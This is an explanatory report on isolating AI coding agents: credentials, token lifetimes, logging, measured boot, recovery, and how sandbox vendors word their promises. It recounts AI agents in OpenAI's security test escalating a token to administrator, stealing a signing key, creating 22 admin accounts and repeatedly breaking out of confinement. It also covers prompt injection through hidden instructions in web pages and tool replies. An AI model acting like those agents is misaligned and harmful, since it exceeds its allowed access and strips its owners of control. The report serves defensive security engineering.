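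*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) analyzes the macaroon design formally, and Birgisson and colleagues credit López-Alt with complete security proofs for three versions of it. Those proofs concern the cryptography, so they don't help if a service skips the signature check. Artifactory's tokens were also signed, but GitLab explains that one part of the server issued replacement tokens without verifying the signatures. An agent changed the rights stated in its token from reader to administrator, and the server returned a valid administrator token.

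A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that a user is still logged in or that an approval system has accepted the request. This proof can expire within seconds. An attacker who controls the kernel can get any proof that the machine can get by itself, so the caveat only helps if the proof depends on something outside the machine. A caveat that ties the token to one network address stops an attacker from using it elsewhere, but the attacker can still send requests from the compromised machine.

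Narrowing the macaroon limits the damage only if the original was never on the compromised machine. If the launcher runs on the same kernel as the agent, an intruder can take s₀ from the launcher's memory and ignore the caveats. The launcher should therefore run elsewhere and send the agent only the narrowed token.

Macaroons have practical drawbacks too. Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them. In the HMAC design, only the issuing service can check a token, because checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key could also create tokens with no caveats.

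### How long a stolen token remains useful

A token that expires 15 minutes after issue is useful to a thief for at most 15 minutes, and for seven and a half on average if the theft happens at a random moment. But an agent that works for hours needs new tokens, and its machine often holds a longer-lived credential for requesting them, which an intruder can also use. The intruder then has access until someone notices the intrusion and stops the renewals, and after that until the last token expires if the service can't cancel it early.

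Suppose the owner notices after six hours and needs another 30 minutes to revoke the machine's credentials:

| Credential on the compromised machine | Longest exposure |
|---|---|
| 15-minute token, with no means of renewal | 15 minutes |
| 15-minute token that the machine can renew | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 24-hour token that the machine can renew | 30 hours 30 minutes |
| One-year token that the owner revokes | 6 hours 30 minutes |
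| One-year token that the owner overlooks | One year |

A renewable 15-minute token is no better than a one-year token that the owner remembers to revoke. Short lifetimes help because forgotten tokens expire by themselves, and an owner may not know every token that exists. OpenAI's agents obtained one-year access tokens from Artifactory during the July incident. CoSAI says that a fixed database password and a reusable key for Hugging Face's private network made the damage there worse, and recommends credentials that cover a single task and expire when the task ends. For a task of known length, a launcher on another machine can issue one token that lasts just long enough and give the agent no way to renew it.

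An automated attacker can do a lot even with a token that expires after 15 minutes. CoSAI counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days in the Hugging Face intrusion, an average of about 41 every 15 minutes. The token's expiry also doesn't undo what the attacker did with it, such as creating a new administrator account.

Short token lifetimes hardly matter if the attacker steals the key that signs the tokens. OpenAI's agents took Artifactory's signing key in July. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a copy of the key material among files left by the earlier activity and created their own administrator token. OpenAI observes that the agents needed no hidden software on the server, because they could produce new credentials whenever they wanted. Replacing the signing key solves this by invalidating every token signed with it.

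### Logs and inspection from outside

Log entries that have already reached another machine are safe from the intruder, provided the compromised machine has permission only to add entries. If it sends them once a minute, the intruder can still destroy up to a minute's worth, which may include the record of the attack. Entries sent after the compromise may be false. An alarm should go off if the machine stops sending entries, but a careful intruder will keep sending ones that look ordinary.

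Once a machine's kernel is compromised, records made by other machines are more useful than its own. A firewall records connections, and a remote service records the requests it receives, whatever the sender's kernel reports. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from unusual calls to an identity service. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of recovering some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base.

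The log server may also be compromised. CoSAI therefore recommends signing entries and regularly publishing checkpoints somewhere independent, so that a reader can detect changes without trusting the server.

Someone must also act on the evidence. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning its network. Staff traced the activity to the security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI blocked the test entirely only after the alert of 19 July, 22 days after the first. The relevant delay when calculating token lifetimes is therefore the time until someone decides to revoke the credentials, which can be much longer than the time until the first alarm.

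A hypervisor offers another source of evidence because it can pause a virtual machine and read its memory from outside. An inspection program on the host can compare the guest kernel's code with a clean copy, or search memory for running processes and compare them with the list the guest reports. The guest kernel can't falsify what the hypervisor reads, but it can rearrange its own data to mislead the inspection program, which interprets memory based on how Linux normally lays out its records. An inspection every ten minutes may also miss an attack whose traces disappear from memory within two minutes.

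This method fails if the host kernel is compromised. It also conflicts with confidential computing, which hides the guest's memory from the host. An agent's owner who rents a server must therefore choose between protecting the agent's data from the server's operator and letting the operator look for intruders in the guest.

### Measured boot

Measured boot records which software a computer loads when it starts. Each stage computes a digest of the next one before running it and sends the digest to a security chip. The chip doesn't let software overwrite its register. It combines the old value with the new digest:

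new value = hash(old value, digest of the next stage)

The final value therefore depends on every stage and their order. The chip can sign the value for another machine to check, which is a form of attestation. If an intruder replaces the kernel file on the disk, the value will be different after the next restart.

An attack on a running kernel changes memory after the measurement, so the register keeps its old value and the chip still signs it. Linux can measure programs as it loads them, but the kernel decides what to measure, so an intruder who controls it can leave programs out. A restart removes changes that exist only in memory, although the intruder can return through the same flaw or a program left on the disk.

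### Rebuilding the machine

The owner can't reliably clean a compromised system with tools that run on it. It is safer to disconnect the machine, erase it and install a known image prepared elsewhere. For an agent in a virtual machine, this means deleting the guest and starting a new one, unless the attacker also reached the host. The owner should also check the project folder before restoring it, because an altered test or build script could start the attack again.

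A clean image may still contain the original flaw, or another one. OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory server after an earlier break-in and put it online on 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked. Less than two days later, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through it again.

Changes on other machines also survive a rebuild. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also shut down six of the agents' containers or groups of containers. The company reinstalled the servers it knew were compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

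The owner must then replace every credential that any program on the kernel held or could reach, not only the agent's. The owner should do this from a clean machine and keep the new credentials off the old one until it has been rebuilt, or the intruder will collect those too. When there are many credentials, the owner is likely to miss some. If a company had to replace 956 and had a 0.5% chance of overlooking each one, it would miss about five on average. A single missed deployment token would let the attacker change the website again.

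Rebuilding the operating system also leaves the firmware in place. Firmware is software stored on chips in the motherboard, network cards, disks and the small management computer that many servers contain. An attacker who controls the kernel on the physical machine may be able to rewrite firmware if the manufacturer left it unprotected or its protection has a flaw. In 2018 the security company ESET reported that attackers had used malicious firmware called LoJax, which survived reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk.

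A guest kernel can normally access only virtual firmware, which disappears with the virtual machine. Physical firmware is therefore at risk mainly after the host is compromised, or when an agent runs directly on a physical computer. Measured boot can reveal altered firmware if an earlier, intact stage measures it, but not if the attacker changed the stage that takes the first measurement. Some processors check that stage in hardware before running it. Without such a check, an owner who suspects the firmware must rewrite the chips with external equipment or replace the machine.

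## What do agent sandboxes promise, and what can they truthfully promise?

Sandbox developers and reviewers usually describe a product by what an agent inside it can't do. For example, Daniel Vaughan's *NVIDIA OpenShell and Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post about running OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside an NVIDIA sandbox, says that under the rules it describes, the agent "cannot" read files outside its workspace folder. This is true only while the kernel enforces the rule, though a reader could easily conclude that those files are safe from anything the agent's code might do. A setting that many users will never look at also determines whether the sandbox requires the rule at all.

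### Six sandboxes and their claims

Five of the following sandboxes normally restrict an agent's processes on the computer's existing kernel. SideKernel gives the agent a virtual machine instead.

| Sandbox | What enforces the limits | Depends on the host's kernel? | What a user may infer from its name or headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor program | Yes | It confines hostile code, whatever the code tries |
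| nono | Landlock on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | Yes | Its "capabilities" stay unforgeable under any attack |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Landlock, seccomp, a network namespace and a proxy | Yes | "Kernel-level isolation" protects against attacks on the kernel |
| Anthropic's sandbox-runtime | Operating-system restrictions on processes | Yes | The agent can safely run unattended |
| OpenAI's Codex sandbox | Operating-system restrictions on processes | Yes | Commands can't affect the rest of the computer |
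| SideKernel | A virtual machine on macOS | Yes, but not on the guest's | Nothing the agent does can reach the Mac |

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) has the clearest threat model. It assumes that the code in the sandbox may be malicious and that the host's kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the software running the agent are all trustworthy. It excludes kernel flaws, side channels, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng write that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

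SideKernel's threat model treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the virtual machine, whatever made it hostile. Prasakis aims to protect the Mac's software and the files the user hasn't shared. He accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything in the shared project folder, and that it can offer malicious network services to the Mac, because SideKernel forwards new ports automatically.

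OpenShell's documentation is less clear. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the default for each setting and the risk of relaxing it, but takes no position on kernel flaws. For work that needs the stronger separation of a virtual machine, NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* recommends running OpenShell's sandboxes in microVMs.

The designs of nono, sandbox-runtime and the Codex sandbox make them depend on the host's kernel, whatever their documentation states. Prasakis lists nono among the shared-kernel sandboxes and places the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex in a group that relies on the operating system or on a language runtime. A language runtime also depends on the kernel.

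### What "kernel-level isolation" means

NVIDIA says OpenShell provides "kernel-level isolation". This is accurate if it means the kernel enforces the isolation, but a reader could also take it to mean that the agent is isolated from the kernel. NVIDIA's marketing encourages the stronger reading. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) claims that container escape techniques can't bypass Landlock and seccomp. NVIDIA's *What is the best coding agent sandbox that supports kernel-level process isolation?* (2026) adds that the isolation holds even where container boundaries are insufficient.

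These claims are true of some escapes. If a configuration mistake lets a process see the host's files, its Landlock rules still apply, because they are attached to the process and not to the container. But many container escapes exploit the kernel, which defeats the Landlock rules too. So NVIDIA's claim is wrong for the escapes that got the most attention in 2026, such as those that Copy Fail made possible.

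OpenShell's promises can also fail when the kernel works correctly. By default, if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, the sandbox starts without the file restrictions and logs a high-severity warning. The agent can then read any file that its user account can. An owner can make Landlock a hard requirement, so that the sandbox won't start without it. Sandlock never starts if the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, which were added in Linux 6.12.

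OpenShell's rules for web requests have a similar default. An owner can write a rule that lets an agent read from a service but not delete anything there. Unless the owner also switches the rule from "audit" to "enforce", OpenShell logs a forbidden deletion but still forwards it. NVIDIA reasonably recommends starting in audit mode to avoid breaking the agent's work, but someone who reads only the policy file would think the deletion was impossible.

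### Misled agents and hostile code

The developers of process sandboxes and microVMs disagree about which design suits coding agents. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for a developer's own computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute beside login keys and source code. They argue that a growing class of failures comes from untrusted data, such as a web page with hidden instructions that the language model follows. The damage occurs when the same agent reads such text, can access private data and can contact outside systems.

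A virtual machine around the whole agent doesn't prevent this, because the private data and the connection are both inside it. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a single process sandbox doesn't either. They propose dividing the task into stages with different rights, connected by pipes that carry text from one program to the next. For instance, one stage could read a private file but not use the network, while the next could use the network but not open the file.

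Sandlock can also reduce a program's rights during a task. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests often doesn't, so the supervisor can remove that access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on the program's name for protection, since hostile code can rename a tool or write its own. They use the name only as a signal to tighten the rules, which the kernel then enforces.

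Advocates of microVMs focus on the code that agents run. The Reliability Engineering's *The Sandboxing Manifesto* calls an agent "untrusted code" because its behavior depends on whatever text it has just read. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* notes that a kernel exploit breaks a container's boundary, and rates microVMs the strongest of the four kinds of isolation it compares. On this view, detailed rules are of little use if one malicious package can remove them all by attacking the kernel.

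Each side is describing a different loss. Over some period, let m be the chance that someone misleads the agent into sending out the project, and s the share of those attempts that detailed rules stop. Let k be the chance that hostile code takes over the kernel beneath the agent, and e the chance that it then escapes from a virtual machine. With m at 10%, s at 70%, k at 1% and e at 2%, the approximate risks are:

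| Loss | Process sandbox with detailed rules | MicroVM with an open network | Detailed rules inside a microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project leaves the machine | m(1 − s) + k = 4% | m + k = 11% | m(1 − s) + k = 4% |
| The attacker controls the host | k = 1% | k × e = 0.02% | k × e = 0.02% |

The percentages are invented, but s affects only the first row and e only the second, whatever their values. Detailed rules reduce the chance that a misled agent gives away the project. A virtual machine protects the rest of the computer from code that has already taken over the agent's kernel. Anyone who compares the two designs on only one of these losses will always underrate the design that addresses the other.

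The values do determine which loss an owner should worry about most. For a company that runs strangers' code on shared servers, k might be 20%, so a process sandbox would leave a 20% chance of losing the host, compared with 0.4% for a microVM. Wang and Zheng agree that the microVM is the better choice there. On a developer's own computer, k used to be low because few attackers would use a valuable kernel exploit on one laptop. OpenAI's Linux runs suggest that such exploits have become much cheaper, so this argument for a process sandbox is now weaker.

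Prasakis is more cautious than some other advocates of microVMs. He considers containers weaker than microVMs, but says that how microVMs compare with Seatbelt depends on the threat model and needs a separate study. He also accepts that Seatbelt may be enough for some uses.

Neither design can check whether an allowed action is a good idea. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious instruction in a tool's reply is well-formed data, so it breaks no rule about system calls. An agent may also save the instruction in its long-term memory and act on it days later, in a fresh sandbox with an uncompromised kernel.

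### Measurements of Sandlock and SideKernel

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a computer with a six-core processor and eight gigabytes of memory:

| Test | Without a sandbox | Sandlock | Docker container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Write requests a second to a Redis database | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
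| Typical time for a small network message and its reply, when Sandlock's supervisor handles each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The extra 35 microseconds on a network message hardly matter to an agent, since a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. Start-up time can matter more. An agent that ran 40 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, would spend about 0.2 seconds starting Sandlock and more than 10 seconds starting Docker containers. Wang and Zheng put the start-up time of a Firecracker microVM at around 100 milliseconds, which would add up to about four seconds.

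But one microVM can run many commands. SideKernel starts one when the user opens a session, and the agent runs all its commands inside it. Fast start-up therefore mainly helps people who want different rules for each command, as Wang and Zheng do.

They also ran ten checks of Sandlock's rules, such as whether a program could read a folder outside its permitted area or connect to an unlisted host. All ten gave the intended result, which shows that the rules work in ordinary use, but none was an attempt to break out of the sandbox.

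Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for the Mac in 23 tests of convenience, such as whether a user could paste an image into a session or keep installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. Prasakis designed the tests and ran them on his own product, and he acknowledges that this may bias the results. He didn't measure SideKernel's speed, and nobody has carried out a formal security review of it.

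Convenience still affects security, because a sandbox protects only the people who use it. Of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's informal survey, only 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in a separate sandbox. A third of the 68 worked in security, so the share among all users is probably lower.

SideKernel can't restrict an agent to a chosen list of websites, which was one of the tests it failed. The user can only leave the network open or block everything except Anthropic's model service. An agent that needs to download packages must therefore run with the network open, and can then send the project folder anywhere. SideKernel gives the Mac strong protection, but it does little about the misled agent that Wang and Zheng have in mind.

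### One sandbox inside another

The two designs can be combined. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux developer, recommends running a coding agent in a simple sandbox with detailed rules, such as Anthropic's sandbox-runtime or his own Landstrip, and putting that sandbox inside a disposable container. Landstrip uses Landlock to apply the same kind of file rules as Anthropic's tool. The sandbox mainly protects files in the user's home folder, while the container protects the rest of the system from accidents, which he expects to happen to anyone who runs agents for long enough.

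For the outer layer, Sakkinen suggests gVisor instead of a microVM. gVisor still puts a second barrier between the agent and the host's kernel, but it doesn't reproduce all of Linux, so the owner should check that it supports the Landlock rules the inner sandbox needs. If gVisor didn't support them, a sandbox with OpenShell's default setting would start without them, and the owner might believe two layers were working when only one was.

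A sandbox nested inside a microVM can't reliably enforce its rules if hostile code takes over the microVM's kernel. But if the owner enforces the network rules on the host, as Vercel does, that code can get the project out only by sending it to a permitted destination that will accept it, or by escaping to the host.

### What an accurate promise must state

Security claims are easy to misread, even when experts write them carefully. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, examined how people understand formal proofs about software. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Yet one of the first search results about seL4's proofs was a page from the project explaining why the proofs don't guarantee this.

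Murray and van Oorschot trace the confusion to different meanings of "secure". Most people take it to mean that a system withstands every possible attack, but a proof covers only attackers with certain stated abilities. Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which customers often discover only after a disaster. They add that people without expertise can't check the assumptions themselves.

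A sandbox usually comes without a proof, so its developers have even more reason to state the conditions. An accurate promise has five parts:

- The attacker: a language model that makes mistakes, a malicious package, code that can exploit the kernel, or the operator of the server.
- The property: for example, that certain programs can't read the contents of certain files.
- The component that enforces it, such as the host's kernel, a hypervisor or a remote service.
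- The assumptions, including the settings that the user must choose.
- What remains if an assumption fails, and what the attacker then gains.

Murray and van Oorschot's distinction between kinds of assumption helps with the fourth part. A user can control some assumptions, such as whether OpenShell requires Landlock, and software can check these before the agent starts. Other assumptions are about the world, such as that the processor works to its specification or that the kernel has no exploitable flaw. No setting can make these true, so the promise has to include an explanation of what happens if they are false.

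A sandbox's settings deserve as much attention as the kernel. Pirch and colleagues studied four agents, including NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the OpenClaw assistant in a restricted environment. Several of the agents' protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, and running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. If a security promise holds only when an expert has configured the agent, the promise should include that configuration.

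Stating the attacker and the property also lets other people test the promise. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* calls a sandbox "a falsifiable claim". "The agent is isolated" is too vague to falsify, because a vendor can reply to any successful attack that isolation meant something else. If the vendor instead promises that code with root in the guest can't read an unshared file, one such read would disprove the promise.

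### Three versions of one claim

"The agent cannot read files outside its folder" has problems even before a kernel attack. A program needs to read some system files to run at all, and OpenShell's default policy allows reading from several system folders. The agent may also ask a program outside the sandbox, such as a search tool, to read a file for it. For a process sandbox, an accurate version could be:

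Programs that the agent starts cannot open files outside the project folder and the listed system folders, even if those programs are malicious. The kernel enforces this, and the sandbox will not start if the kernel lacks the necessary features. The promise does not cover code that exploits a flaw in the kernel, files that were already open when the sandbox started, or programs outside the sandbox that read files at the agent's request. An attacker who takes over the kernel can read the computer's other files and copy the passwords and tokens that its programs hold.

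For a microVM, the promise can include an attacker who controls the guest kernel:

> Code in the virtual machine can read only the files on its own disk and the folders shared with it, even if that code controls the guest kernel. The hypervisor and the host's operating system enforce this limit, and the promise does not cover flaws in either of them or in the processor. Code that controls the guest kernel can read everything in the virtual machine, including any token, and can send it wherever the host allows. An attacker who escapes to the host can read the host's files too.

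The user can undermine this version of the promise even if the hypervisor has no flaws. If the project folder is writable, the agent's code can alter a build script there, and the user may later run that script on the host with their own permissions. A developer who offers this promise should therefore tell users to check or rebuild the project before running it outside the virtual machine.

If the credentials are on another machine, the developer can add a further promise:

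> A separate broker holds the key to the code-hosting service and accepts at most 100 requests an hour from this machine, all for one repository. An attacker who controls the guest kernel or the host cannot copy the key, but until someone disconnects the machine, they can make any request the broker accepts. This promise does not cover a compromise of the broker or the service.

This addition limits the damage elsewhere but doesn't strengthen the folder rule. SideKernel provides part of this protection. Its credential proxy is a broker on the Mac itself, so it protects the agent's login from the guest kernel but not from an attacker who escapes to the host. A first login made inside the sandbox is an exception, because the login details are briefly in the virtual machine before SideKernel moves them to the Mac's password store.

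### What capabilities add to each version

Capabilities help in two ways. While the component that checks them is sound, they limit each program to what it needs. After that component fails, they can still reduce the loss if the machine held few rights to begin with. How much they help depends on where the check takes place:

| Design | While every component holds | After the agent's code takes over its own kernel | After the host falls |
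|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Each program can use only the files and connections it was given | No limits remain on this machine, because the agent's kernel is the host's | The same |
| MicroVM | The same, if the guest also has detailed rules | The guest still has only the shared folders and permitted connections | No limits remain on this machine |
| MicroVM with credentials elsewhere | The same | The same, and the guest has no keys to copy | The broker's limits still apply |

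A shared folder works like a capability the host has given the virtual machine. The guest kernel can misuse it but can't turn it into access to another folder, because the host checks every request. A developer should therefore enforce the most important limits on the host, and use the guest for rules that distinguish between the agent's programs.

The second benefit holds even if every component on the machine is compromised. Suppose a developer can write to 40 code repositories and the agent needs only one. An attacker who takes over the kernel can alter all 40 if the agent has the developer's personal token, but only one if the agent has a token for that single repository and the developer's own token isn't on the same machine. "Capability-based" is therefore a useful description of a sandbox only if the sandbox also reduces the rights on the machine. A sandbox that precisely restricts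 which files the agent can access, but leaves the developer's personal token in another program's memory, offers only the first benefit.

### Are the caveats obvious or useless?

Sandbox documentation should mention that the sandbox depends on the kernel, even though every program does. People who build sandboxes know this, but NVIDIA's marketing pages make claims that ignore it. In Prasakis's survey, 35 people used coding agents but had never run them in a separate sandbox, and seven of them gave as a reason that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. They may be right, but they can judge this only if they know which attacks the built-in sandbox covers.

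A promise with many exceptions is still useful, because people can use the exceptions to decide what precautions to take. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws and recommend microVMs for shared servers, so a hosting company can see that Sandlock alone won't meet its needs. A developer who reads that a kernel compromise exposes every token on the computer has a reason to install updates quickly and keep important tokens elsewhere. Neither would learn this from an unqualified promise that "the agent cannot read files outside its folder."

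Stating a guarantee's limits can also show researchers where to look for flaws. In 2012, the team that proved seL4's confidentiality wrote that the theorem might miss a hidden channel if the kernel failed to clear a part of the processor that the kernel never read, for example after a faulty adaptation to a new processor. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month a colleague found such a channel on the processor the team had already used for the proof. The team then began a systematic search for others. They would have had less reason to search if they had simply claimed that seL4 prevented all leaks.

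The objection that users won't read the conditions is harder to answer. Most people will see only the headline, so the most important condition belongs there. "The agent's code can't open files outside its folder unless it breaks the kernel" is short enough for a product page. The sandbox can also check the user's settings and refuse to start if they are wrong, so people don't have to remember the right ones.

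An accurately described sandbox can still be weak. Murray and van Oorschot warn that researchers can make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker, and a sandbox developer can similarly make a promise easier to keep by declaring every difficult attack out of scope. Buyers therefore need to know how likely the excluded attacks are. For example, a process sandbox that excludes kernel flaws doesn't cover an attack that the machine in the earlier patching example was exposed to more than a third of the time.
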